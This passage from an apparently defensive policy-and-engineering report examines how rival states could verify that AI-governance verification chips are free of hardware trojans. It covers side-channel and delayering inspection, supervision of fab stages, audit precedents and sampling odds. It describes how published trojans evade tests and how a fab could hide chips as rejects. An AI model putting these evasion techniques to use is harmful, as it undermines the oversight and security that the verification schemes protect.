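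Testing every possible input would take too long. If a trojan is triggered by one 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and trying a billion a second would take about 585 years. A trojan could also require several numbers in the right order.

Becker and colleagues showed that a trojan could pass even tests aimed at the circuit it had changed. They took Intel's design for the random number generator in its Ivy Bridge processors, which helps create encryption keys, and altered only the doping of some transistors. The generator's output then depended on just 32 random bits. Someone who knew this could find a key by trying about 4.3 billion possibilities, which is easy for a computer. To anyone else the numbers still looked random, and they passed the standard statistical tests published by NIST, the American standards agency.

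The altered design also passed the generator's built-in self-test, which runs a fixed input through the circuit and compares a short checksum of the result with the correct one. To protect the chip's secrets, Intel's design allowed no other functional test of this part, which made the trojan harder to find.

In a second case, Becker and colleagues altered the power consumption of two gates in an encryption circuit. Every output stayed correct, so no test of the logic could have detected the change. But an attacker who knew what to look for could work out the secret key from the circuit's power consumption.

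### Checking a chip without opening it

Extra circuitry uses power, gives off heat and slows some signals slightly. Engineers can measure these side effects, known as side channels, and compare them with those of a chip they know to be clean. This leaves every tested chip usable. But it requires a clean chip for comparison, and two rivals who both trusted one would already have solved much of their problem. Clean chips also differ a little from each other, and this normal variation can mask a small trojan.

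Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, added analogue trojans to an openly published processor design and had the chip manufactured on a 65-nanometre process. The smallest trojan was about the size of a single logic component. Once triggered, the trojans gave an ordinary program full control of the processor. They worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of the five ordinary test programs set them off.

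The trojan's power use was far smaller than the processor's normal fluctuations. It delayed the affected signals by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a processor with a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds. Yang and colleagues concluded that existing side-channel methods would not detect it. They suggested using trusted circuits to monitor untrusted ones, which again assumes that the two sides have trusted circuits.

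*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) proposes a check based on a chip's electromagnetic emissions that doesn't require a clean chip for comparison. If such methods work well, they would remove one obstacle to detection, but a trojan that barely changes the emissions would still be hard to find.

Inspectors can also look through the back of a chip using infrared light, which passes through silicon. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed chips this way with a slightly modified digital camera. The method is cheap and works on chips already installed in a product. However, it shows features only down to about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and modern transistors are far smaller.

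Infrared light also cannot pass through metal, so most of the wiring stays hidden. Flashbots thinks the method might reveal a digital trojan with a complicated trigger, if designers used other techniques to force trojans to be large. The method would almost certainly miss a trojan as small as Yang's. It also requires the back of the chip to be exposed, which rules out some coatings that protect chips from tampering.

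X-rays can show much finer detail without damaging the chip. But the best method needs a particle accelerator, so it could at most check a few samples.

### Taking a chip apart

The most thorough physical check is delayering, in which technicians remove a chip's layers one by one and image each. This destroys the chip. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, review 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished hardware and describe the usual steps.

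Technicians first remove the packaging, usually with acid. They often cut through one sample to measure the layers' thickness and identify their materials. They strip the layers from another sample with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam. They must keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the next layer.

A scanning electron microscope then photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles, lines up the layers and identifies the wires and transistors. Inspectors can compare the result with the layout. If they have no layout, or don't trust it, they can try to reconstruct the whole circuit, which is much more work.

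Imaging time depends heavily on how much detail inspectors want. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from a few minutes to nearly 31 days for a chip 1.5 millimetres square made on an old 130-nanometre process.

Becker and colleagues had expected changes in doping to be extremely difficult to see this way. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope could reveal them. They tested a chip that used the same kind of doping differences to hide its design from copiers. After stripping it down to the layer of contacts just above the transistors, they could tell all four combinations of doping apart. Inspectors can therefore find doping trojans if they do the extra work of imaging this layer, which took up to 16 times as many pictures as a layer of wiring.

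To speed up inspection, Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies of a chip, stripping each one down to a different layer and scanning them all at once, perhaps with multi-beam microscopes. But each copy would then have only one layer checked. If the fab had altered only a few chips, inspectors would be more likely to miss a trojan than if they examined every layer of each sample.

Delayering can also lead to disputes, because it destroys the chip. Flashbots notes that it is hard to tie microscope images to a particular chip. If Chinese inspectors produced pictures of a trojan, an American fab could reply that the pictures were fake or showed a different chip. The two sides would do better to take the chip apart together, much as inspectors and their hosts jointly recorded measurements at the missile plants.

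Published methods also call for caution. Karadağ and colleagues found that academic research was falling further behind modern manufacturing, partly because the equipment costs millions of dollars. They examined all 30 sets of software, images or other materials published with the 187 papers and could reproduce the key results for only seven.

### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

The best public test of delayering comes from Puschner and colleagues. Team member Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured on processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. The team could not add trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The real chips then appeared to contain changes that were not in the design, and his colleagues had to find them without knowing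 where they were.

Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors that each do a simple job. Moos made ten changes per chip at random positions. In four places the chip had a working cell where the altered file showed only filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the file. The searchers removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the bottom layer, where the cells are, and had software compare each cell with the design. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

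| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

They found 37 of the 40 changes. The 517 false alarms, often caused by dirt on the chips, were few enough for people to check by eye. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where the cells were smallest and the images noisier.

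The search covered only the bottom layer, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above. It also covered only small areas, and scanning just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 16 days to scan the same layer of a 10-square-millimetre chip, and more than three years for a leading AI chip of about 800 square millimetres. This is a strong reason to keep a verification chip small and simple.

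Inspectors who miss half of the replaced cells may still detect a trojan, because a trojan often needs several changes. If they had an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting each of five replaced cells, they would miss all five only about 3 per cent of the time. But unlike Moos, a saboteur would not choose the cells at random.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to see what a more careful saboteur could do. Their improved software missed none of the original changes. But they also found pairs of cells that look the same in the images and have different functions, often with opposite outputs. By their measure, five pairs looked identical at 28 nanometres, one each at 90 and 40, and none at 65. In simulated processors, swapping a few look-alike cells removed a basic security protection.

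Sharper pictures of the same kind might not solve this, because the similarity comes mostly from the cells' design. Microscope methods that show doping could separate some pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be expensive across a whole chip. They recommend that designers avoid the look-alike cells, which should make the chip only slightly larger or slower. Two states designing a verification chip together could make this a rule.

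The saboteur in this research could only swap cells from the fab's standard library. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence would work against an attacker with essentially unlimited control over manufacturing. A fab acting on its government's orders might have nearly that much control, which is a reason to watch production as well as examine the finished chips.

### Using AI to read the images

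Reading the wiring is a separate problem, and AI made a clear difference to it in 2026. Wires look different from chip to chip and even from layer to layer, so researchers have usually had to retune their software each time. Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues adapted an image-recognition model made by Meta in *SAMSEM* (2026). They used pictures of 48 wiring layers from 14 chips, made on processes from 200 down to 20 nanometres.

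They counted mistakes that would change the circuit, such as a broken wire or a false connection. After training on seven of the chips, the model had an error rate of 0.72 per cent on new images of those chips and 5.53 per cent on the seven it had never seen. The best earlier method they could reproduce had error rates of 4.44 and 22.25 per cent.

The lower figure is probably the better guide for a supervised plant, because inspectors would see the same design repeatedly and could train the model on it. Even so, if the model misread 0.72 per cent of the wires on a million-wire chip, people would have about 7,000 to check. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) still lists noise, uneven image quality and complex structures as obstacles to reading chips accurately.

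AI also does little to speed up the physical work. Gehrmann and colleagues say that preparing and photographing a chip can take weeks to months, while their model can run on an ordinary consumer computer.

### When the designer is the suspect

Comparing a chip with its layout can reveal a trojan only if the trojan isn't already in the layout. Puschner's and Dorschel's teams both assumed the layout was trustworthy and looked for changes made after the design was finished. If the designer put the trojan in the layout, an honest fab will copy it, and the chip will match the layout under the microscope. Comparing chips with each other would not help either, because they would all contain the same trojan.

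Baker and colleagues note that hardware security researchers often distrust the manufacturer but trust the designer. Rival states cannot assume the designer is trustworthy, since China would have reason to suspect an American design even if a Chinese fab made the chip.

After confirming that the chip matches the layout, inspectors would therefore have to show that the layout matches the circuit the designer declared, with nothing analogue added. They could reconstruct the circuit from the layout, or run the design software again and compare the results. Baker and colleagues warn that the software may produce a different layout each time and that running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

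Chip companies already use mathematical proofs to check that a circuit matches the more abstract description they made it from. This part of the work is fairly well developed, provided both sides trust the software.

Someone then has to judge whether the declared circuit is itself harmless. Engineers describe a chip's behaviour in a kind of programming language, based on written specifications that can run to thousands of pages. Formal verification can prove that a design has a particular property, such as never sending a secret key to an output. But people have to think of the property first, and a clever designer would look for one they had missed. The method is also laborious for complex chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using it on narrow designs and expect AI to make it cheaper.

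The designer may also be able to compromise a finished chip, even one made without hidden changes, because designers normally hold the key that approves updates to a chip's built-in software. Baker and colleagues say the parties would need a way to revoke that key.

Two states could write the design together or start from a public one, so that neither had to trust the other's work. They would still need to see the layout, but a fab gives designers the kit of cells and rules for its process under confidentiality agreements that usually cover the finished layout too. Flashbots found that the most advanced process with a public kit was 130 nanometres. Making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much, with power use or speed five to ten times worse. But a 130-nanometre chip would have larger features for inspectors to image, and both states could read its full layout.

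## Which stages of chip production inspectors would have to watch

Even if both states can read the chips' layout, inspectors can take apart only a few of the finished chips. To trust the rest, they need evidence of what happened in the fab.

Fabs process wafers in batches called lots, usually of 25. One lot of 200-millimetre wafers holds about 70,000 dies of 10 square millimetres, a plausible size for a simple verification chip. If nearly all the dies worked, about 15 lots would yield a million chips.

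A mature 130-nanometre process needs very roughly 30 masks and 400 to 500 steps. A leading process needs about 80 masks and, by Averroes' count, over 1,000 steps. Wafers spend much of their time waiting for machines, so fabs typically take one to two days per mask layer. At a day and a half per layer, the mature process takes about six weeks and the leading process about 17. Mask making, testing and packaging add several weeks.

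*NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman 2023) describes a Pentagon pilot project in which Intel and GlobalFoundries fabricated three designs on fairly advanced processes. The fabs received the designs in December 2022 and finished the wafers in May 2023.

Inspectors could not follow every step closely, but they may not have to. A trojan usually changes only a few chosen transistors or wires. The fab needs a pattern to single those out, and nearly all its patterns come from masks. Most machines that don't use masks treat the whole wafer surface alike.

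### From the approved layout to the masks

The fab's staff alter the layout file before anyone makes a mask from it. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from an American defence industry association, describes two of the changes. One is optical correction, in which software distorts the shapes on the mask so that the printed shapes come out right even though light blurs as it passes through very fine patterns. The other is filler metal, which staff add to keep each layer flat when the fab polishes it. The masks therefore never match the approved layout exactly, and a saboteur could hide a change among the legitimate ones.

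Filler is fairly easy to check, because it should not connect to any circuit. Inspectors could check the optical correction by simulating how the corrected shapes will print and comparing the result with the approved layout. An accurate simulation needs a model of the fab's light source, lenses and light-sensitive coating, which is a process secret. A cruder model might be enough at 130 nanometres, where correction mostly nudges edges and corners, because adding a transistor or moving a wire is a much bigger change.

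Inspectors may also have trouble getting a complete design file. Coleman recounts that the developers of a chip for military satellite-navigation receivers were required to give the government all their design information, but confidentiality agreements with suppliers kept important blocks of circuitry out of the files. As a result, reviewers could not fully rebuild and check the design. The designers of a verification chip would have to avoid blocks that came with such agreements.

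The mask shop converts the corrected file into instructions for an electron beam, which draws the pattern on a plate. NDIA notes that mask shops already check these instructions against the layout file and photograph the masks with electron microscopes. Software can turn the photographs back into a layout. Inspectors could use the same methods with their own microscope and software.

A mask is much easier to check than a chip. The printing machine normally shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size, so a 130-nanometre line is 520 nanometres wide on the mask. Inspection leaves the mask usable, and the same 30 or so masks print every chip in the run. Checking the masks reveals the chip's design, which the two states would share anyway, and the fab's optical corrections, but almost nothing about temperatures, gases or doping.

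Inspectors would then have to make sure the fab used the masks they had approved. Masks wear out, and NDIA points out that each replacement gives someone with a stolen copy of the design a chance to slip in an altered version. NDIA considers tampering with a finished mask less likely because several people would have to work together to get it past inspection, but a fab acting on its government's orders could arrange that.

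### Inside the clean room

At each lithography step, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A scanner then shines light through a mask to print the pattern on one small area after another. A saboteur could switch masks for some of those areas, so that only some dies carried the trojan, or add an exposure through an unlisted mask. To rule this out, inspectors need to know which mask the scanner used for each exposure. They do not need to know the focus or the dose of light, which are process secrets. Some extra exposures are legitimate, because fabs strip off badly aligned patterns and print them again.

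A few machines can make patterns without a mask. Electron-beam writers draw directly on a wafer, and focused ion beams, which engineers use to investigate faults, can cut or join individual wires. Both are far too slow to alter a million chips, but a saboteur might need to alter only a few. Inspectors would have to keep the wafers away from these machines.

Doping looks like the worst stage to supervise. A machine fires charged atoms of an element such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon, and the fab then heats the wafer to settle them in place. The change is hard to see afterwards, even with an electron microscope. The element, energy, dose and angle largely determine how the transistors behave, so fabs guard these settings closely.

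A doping machine dopes every exposed part of the wafer in the same way. The doping trojan that Becker and colleagues designed for Intel's random number generator changed only selected transistors, so a fab would have to alter the mask that determines which transistors are shielded. An inspector comparing masks could find the change without learning any of the doping settings.

A change to the process settings would affect every transistor of the same type on the wafer. It could make the chips wear out early or disrupt circuits that need their transistors to switch at a particular voltage. NDIA points out that a saboteur who did this would also have to keep the fab's routine monitoring data looking normal. Fabs put test transistors in the strips between dies, and inspectors could measure some of these for themselves. The readings would reveal little to anyone who had the fab's design kit,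 which already describes how its transistors behave.

Etching and deposition happen in sealed chambers, and the gases, pressures, temperatures and times are process secrets. A saboteur could make an insulating layer too thin, so that it broke down after a year or two, but this too would normally affect the whole wafer. Inspectors could catch much of this sabotage by measuring the layers and running some chips hot until they failed. To rule out such sabotage by watching, they would need to know the settings and have enough expertise to recognise bad ones.

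The fab builds the wiring one layer at a time by printing, etching, filling with metal and polishing. An altered mask could reroute a wire. Inspectors can photograph each layer before the next one covers it, without destroying anything. They could pick dies at random and compare the pictures with the layout. Getting the same pictures from a finished chip means taking it apart, which NDIA estimated would cost about $200,000 for a 25-square-millimetre chip on a 14-nanometre process.

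Fabs already check some wafers between steps for line width, layer thickness, alignment and defects. A dishonest host could falsify the results or steer the measurements away from altered dies, so inspectors would have to choose which dies to examine and control the microscope themselves. With enough pictures, they could also estimate how many defects the fab produces, which companies keep secret.

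### Testing, packaging and key loading

Once the wafers are complete, probes test each die and software maps the good ones. This testing may happen outside the fab. According to the Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow*, the Pentagon's custom-chip customers typically receive prototypes as dies or wafers that have not been functionally tested.

Test engineers can change a chip as well as check it. Their machines can burn fuses that switch features on or off, or that disable the connections used for testing. A saboteur could leave those connections enabled on a few chips without altering a mask. Inspectors would have to approve the test program and read the fuses on the finished chips. They could work out the yield from the map of good dies.

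*UTAC Public Site Security Target* (Goh, 2018) describes a plant in Singapore that tests and packages secure chips. Workers grind the wafers thinner, saw them into dies and package the good ones. They scan a barcode on each lot's paperwork, and computers load the correct settings into the grinding machines. The plant accounts for every die, good or bad, at each stage. Staff seal what is left of each wafer and move secure chips in locked cages.

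These measures make it hard to steal a chip, but they would not stop the plant's managers from replacing good dies with the same number of altered ones. To prevent that, inspectors would need a chain of custody from the wafer to the finished package. Flashbots estimates that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and similar steps, which creates many chances to swap it. Packaging reveals relatively little about how the fab works, so the host should have less reason to object to inspectors there.

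The Singapore plant also loads secret keys into chips. Its testing machines fetch them from a server that the customer controls, while the plant provides an isolated network and physical security. This helps protect the keys from the plant's staff but not from the customer. If chips make their own keys, inspectors only have to watch someone record each chip's public key, which others use to check its signatures. Flashbots also suggests creating the keys only after the chips reach their operator, so that nobody in the supply chain can steal them. Inspectors would then have to watch the keys being created at the data centre.

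| Stage | Possible hidden change | What inspectors would need | Secrets this would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| File preparation and optical correction | Extra or moved shapes | Files from before and after correction, and a way to simulate printing | Optical model; corrections |
| Mask writing and inspection | Altered pattern on every chip | Their own images of every mask, including replacements | Corrections, but little else about the process |
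| Lithography | Different or extra mask for some dies | Record of the mask in every exposure | Number and order of masks |
| Doping | Weakened transistors across a wafer | Mask checks and test-transistor readings; full certainty would take the settings | Few from readings; very valuable ones from settings |
| Etching and deposition | Layers that fail early | Thickness measurements and ageing tests; full certainty would take the settings | Layer dimensions; recipes if inspectors see the settings |
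| Wiring layers | Rerouted or added wires | Pictures of each layer before the next covers it | Some defects and dimensions |
| In-line measurement | False results; altered dies left out | Control of the microscope and choice of dies | Defect rates |
| Wafer test | Open test connections; wrong fuse settings | Approved test program and fuse readings | Yield |
| Cutting and packaging | Swapped dies | Unbroken custody and a count of every die | Few |
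| Key loading | Copied keys | Keys made on the chip; witnessed list of public keys | Almost none |

### The software that runs the fab

Someone standing in a modern fab would see very little of this. Wafers travel in closed pods, often on tracks under the ceiling, and the machines work behind closed doors. The people in clean suits mostly maintain equipment and deal with problems. Production-control software keeps the list of steps for each lot, picks a machine for each step and sends it the full set of settings, called a recipe. An engineer could send a lot through an extra exposure by adding one line to the list, and nobody on the floor would notice.

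Coleman, then chief scientist of the US Air Force, led a panel of 27 experts who examined how the Pentagon checks its chips. They concluded that people-based controls at leading fabs would be costly and add little, because these plants already run on data. They thought the reverse was true of old plants with no automation, where data-based checks would add little. A supervised plant using a mature process might fall between the two, so watching the staff could be somewhat more useful there than at a leading fab.

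Engineers often have good reasons to depart from the usual steps. They may run a few wafers at different settings to try to improve the yield, hold a lot while they investigate a fault, or send it to another machine after a breakdown. The two states could ban experiments on verification chips, but machines would still break down.

The host could give inspectors a hash of each recipe without revealing the settings. If the hash stayed the same from lot to lot, inspectors would know that the recipe had not changed, but not whether it was harmless to begin with or whether the machine had followed it. Fab machines have their own computers, some of them old. Lapedus (2020), in *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards*, reported that chipmakers were helping to write new security standards for fab equipment, partly because old machines were vulnerable.

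The Pentagon has tried using production data to look for tampering, an approach it calls quantifiable assurance. An unexpected delay might mean someone had taken a batch of wafers aside, and unusual records might mean the fab had treated that batch differently from others. In the pilot project, the companies were already collecting all the data the government wanted except the country of origin, but persuading them to share proprietary data was a major obstacle. Reviewers also struggled with the amount of data, though they found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities on the design side.

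Ilhan and colleagues suggest that neutral authorities could verify manufacturing, using ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises a proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip company AMD for a secure, unalterable record of every major manufacturing step. This would stop the host from rewriting records later, but not from entering false ones, so inspectors would need at least a few sensors of their own, especially on the scanners.

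Outside auditors already look at some production-control software. The British Standards Institution's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers two such systems, SiView and PROMIS, at GlobalFoundries' fab in Malta, New York. It concerns how the company manages the security of customers' information, not whether the software sends the right recipe to a machine.

### What a visitor could learn

Recipes are probably a fab's most valuable secrets, and among the hardest for a visitor to see, because they are stored on computers and a visitor would have to read them from a screen or a printout. The order of steps is easier to learn, because a visitor could work out much of it by following a batch of wafers from machine to machine.

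A visitor to a fab can see who made the machines, how many there are of each kind and how they are arranged. An experienced engineer could use this to estimate the fab's capacity and find its bottlenecks. Labels on pipes and containers may reveal materials. Anyone who counts the dies going into packaging and the wafers they came from can estimate the yield, which is not visible on the floor.

Inspectors could also learn other customers' secrets. Labels on pods may show customers' names, and masks and microscope pictures show their designs. The Trusted Access Program Office offers space on wafers that carry several companies' chips. Unless a verification chip had its own masks and wafers, inspectors would have to examine other companies' designs too.

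Under managed access, the host could cover screens and labels, but it would struggle to disguise a room full of lithography scanners. The host might put the supervised machines in a separate area. Coleman's panel also noted that every manufacturer's process differs and that no standard governs how fabs run their lines. Inspectors would therefore have to learn each fab's methods in some detail, which is what the host wants to prevent.

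These secrets matter less in an old fab because, as Flashbots points out, the technology is already well understood.

### The Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme

Companies let outside security auditors into their fabs when it helps them win orders. Since 2004 the Pentagon has bought custom chips from approved suppliers through its Trusted Foundry programme. The agency in charge, DMEA, accredits designers, mask makers, fabs, packaging plants and testers, according to its *Trusted Supplier Program*. IBM was the programme's only source of relatively advanced chips for the first ten years. GlobalFoundries then bought the company's chip business and kept IBM's trusted fab in the programme through an American subsidiary.

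Trusted Foundry accreditation rests on the trustworthiness of people and procedures. Auditors look at who has security clearance, who can reach classified designs and how staff handle wafers and masks. DMEA says the programme prevents deliberate tampering, but Coleman's panel found that it mainly protects secrets and "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice keeps the chips intact. The panel thought it reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that workers with clearances had not sabotaged production. The United States and China could hardly make the same assumption about workers cleared by the other.

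The programme's assessors work side by side with the suppliers, but they are only a partial precedent for resident inspectors because the assessors and suppliers are trying to keep secrets from the same outsiders. The cost of such arrangements is also unclear. Estimates for adding controls for classified work to a commercial fab ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel found none of them credible without further justification.

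In July 2020 the Pentagon began shifting towards "quantifiable assurance" so that it could buy advanced chips from ordinary commercial fabs. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found that officials had missed a January 2021 deadline for new standards. The National Security Agency had also declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time. Coleman's panel called "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer, since nobody can measure assurance, but thought the data checks were promising and recommended combining them with the older accreditation.

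The panel rated tampering as highly likely to succeed during design, packaging, testing and configuration, and unlikely to succeed during mask making and wafer fabrication. It said an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip or process in the fab unnoticed, and it advised the Pentagon not to prioritize extra security there.

Fabs may still need inspectors despite this finding, because the panel was considering threats to what it called "an already good commercial process". If the fab's own managers are the saboteurs, they control the checks that normally make sabotage so difficult. The panel's warning about packaging, testing and configuration applies whoever the saboteur is.

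### Audits of smart-card plants

Chips for bank cards and passports often go through security evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international standard. As part of these evaluations, auditors visit the plants that design, make and package the chips. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023) sets out what the auditors look for. Security agencies from six European countries drew it up with industry's help.

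Plants have to control access, vet staff and keep track of masks, wafers and scrap. Two authorised people should be present throughout the most sensitive work. One suggested way to destroy unwanted chips is to use a mill that cuts every edge of each die three times. The plant's systems must also ensure that workers use only the planned recipes, in the right order, and document every step. Inspectors of verification chips would want a rule close to that last one.

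Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, has certified GlobalFoundries' fab in Dresden until June 2028 (BSI 2026). The previous certificate ran from March 2024 to May 2026 (BSI 2024). The BSI expressly gives no warranty of the site. It also certified the company's fabs in Singapore after a German laboratory had evaluated them (BSI 2024).

Western auditors have had a role at Chinese fabs. *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025) sets out the terms for evaluating two fabs in Wuxi, near Shanghai. A French laboratory is the evaluator, and France's cybersecurity agency is the certifier. The evaluation covers the clean rooms, the server rooms, the warehouse for secure products and the room where staff prepare layout files. A Chinese chip company was thus prepared to open some very sensitive areas to foreigners to get a useful certificate.

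Fei lists seven threats, including burglars, hackers, careless trainees and bribed employees, but not the fab's owner or the Chinese government. The evaluation does not count the integrity of the production machines as an "asset" to protect in its own right, although the site must take measures to ensure it. Site auditors mainly examine locks, procedures and records. They do not stay to follow a particular lot, compare its circuits with an approved layout or confirm that the machines did what the records show.

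Rival states could still build on these audits, which cover theft, hacking and scrap fairly thoroughly. TrustCB, a certification body, says its audit reports can be reused under several schemes, so a plant might not have to admit a new audit team for each one.

### The stages to watch without a break

At a minimum, inspectors would probably have to watch the approved masks, the scanners while they print verification chips, and everything from the last exposure until someone records the chips' keys. They could check the layout file and its corrections once for each design. For doping, etching and deposition, they could rely on test transistors, pictures of randomly chosen dies and hashes of the recipes. A determined host might still get a wafer-wide weakness past these checks, but would have much more trouble hiding a precise trojan.

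Someone could swap an approved mask for an altered one in minutes, so inspectors have to keep every approved mask in view or under seal, both in storage and on its way to the scanner. At the scanner, they need their own record of which mask printed which wafers.

The fab could also print a second set of wafers with altered masks, perhaps at another site, and swap it for the supervised lot. Inspectors could check for a swap each time the lot returns to the scanners, which happens about 30 times. They would then not have to follow it through more than 400 steps, which would take them all over the fab and past most of its secrets. The number engraved on a wafer is easy to copy, so inspectors might instead identify the wafer by the tiny random misalignments between its layers, which fabs already measure and which would be much harder to reproduce. Between visits to the scanners, the wafers would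 mostly be in machines that cannot target individual transistors.

Wafers do not return for this check after their last exposure, so inspectors would have to watch them or keep them under seal through final processing, testing, cutting and packaging. If packaging happens at another site, inspectors would have to travel with the wafers or seal them for the journey.

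## Counting chips at the exit versus certifying every chip

Inspectors could count packaged verification chips at the plant's exit, where the missile inspectors did most of their work. A count would be enough for some agreements, but inspectors at the exit could not tell whether any of the chips contained a trojan.

The missile inspectors checked a property they could see from outside, the size of an object too large to hide. A trojan is invisible from outside, and the chip's small size alone would defeat the method used at Votkinsk and Magna. At Magna, inspectors could ignore any vehicle whose cargo was shorter than 3.25 metres, because they were looking for something bigger. A verification chip of 10 square millimetres is smaller than a lentil, so inspectors could not rule anything out by size and would have to search every lunch box and waste bin.

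Even a perfect search would only show how many chips were leaving. An altered chip can have the same size, weight and markings as a clean one. Huang describes a study of memory cards labeled with the same brand and capacity. Once acid had dissolved the casings, the chips inside turned out to vary widely.

A count can be slightly wrong and still be useful, since a state that hid 50 AI chips out of a million would gain very little. Certification has to be much stricter, because one altered chip among a million certified ones might be enough to steal an AI model.

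### Proposals for counting AI chips

Most proposals for inspecting fabs involve counting. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a directory of who owns each advanced AI chip, so that inspectors can later pick chips at random in data centres and check what those chips have been used for. The count would start on the production lines, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Wafers would then travel under a chain of custody to the plants that cut and package them. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Each chip's unique number would enter the directory when the chip reached its final owner.

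Baker sketches a hypothetical system that would count chip-making machines as well as chips. At the most advanced fabs, inspectors would monitor the exits for both, presumably because a host could use missing machines to equip a secret plant. The most advanced lithography scanners are about the size of a bus, so portal monitoring works much better for them than for chips.

Other proposals rely more on access to the plant. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind they are. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would also have inspectors check the host's stated capacity for the fab. They list cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits as possible methods. They think states could set up such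 inspections in less than a year, given political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require plants to stop making AI chips unless they were monitored. Monitoring would cover the chips from fabrication through sale to installation, and the parties could set an annual cap on output. If an agreement closed a fab altogether, inspectors might not need to enter it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests confirming a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use.

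In a working fab, the tally would resemble the IAEA's accounts for nuclear material:

dies on finished wafers = dies shipped + dies in stock + rejects

A fab could evade an exit count by passing off working chips as rejects. Suppose it finishes 100,000 dies, of which 70,000 work, but declares only 60,000 working ones. It can then smuggle out 10,000 good chips as scrap. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the wafer tests or seeing the rejects destroyed, but either would reveal the yield, which is a process secret. Most advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory made mostly by two or three companies, so inspectors could compare the count with deliveries of that memory.

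High-bandwidth memory would also help inspectors confirm that a fab makes only permitted designs. AI chips currently have far more of it than phone chips made on similar processes, and they have large blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could recognise these features without checking every transistor.

### The odds of picking an altered chip

Certifying chips by sampling means taking some of them apart and drawing conclusions about the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand finished devices. Testers would feed each one unusual inputs, check that it disables itself when someone tampers with it, and image its chip in detail.

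Let p be the share of chips that inspectors pick at random, and n the number of altered chips. Each altered chip escapes selection with probability 1 − p. All of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that inspectors pick at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is one in a thousand, inspectors have a 0.1 per cent chance of picking an altered chip if there is only one. Their chance of picking at least one is 9.5 per cent if there are 100 altered chips, 63 per cent if there are 1,000 and 95 per cent if there are 3,000. Aarne and Petrie correctly give 63 per cent for 1,000 altered chips, but in their footnote they describe the formula as the probability that inspectors pick no altered chips, when it is the probability that they pick at least one.

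They also suggest saving money by doing the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sampled chips. If testers fully imaged a tenth of the sample, they would check just one chip in 10,000 for trojans that only imaging could reveal. The chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips would then drop from 63 per cent to under 10 per cent.

Inspectors also have to recognise the alteration when they see it. If they do so with probability q, and each miss is independent, the chance of catching at least one altered chip becomes:

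1 − (1 − pq)^n

If inspectors miss half of the altered chips they examine, their chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips falls from 63 to 39 per cent, and their chance of catching a batch of 3,000 falls from 95 to 78 per cent. They can make up for this by doubling the sample.

A larger sample does not help if the imaging method cannot show the change. Some of the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found would go undetected under the same microscope every time. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* distinguishes between random and systematic errors in nuclear inspections, and treats systematic ones as the more conservative assumption. Suppose the method has a 50 per cent chance of being able to reveal a particular trojan. With 3,000 altered chips and one in a thousand sampled, the chance of catching the saboteur is half of 95 per cent, or about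 48 per cent. That chance can never exceed 50 per cent, however many chips the inspectors destroy. They would do better to examine some of the samples with a different method.

### Destroying 9,500 chips to find one

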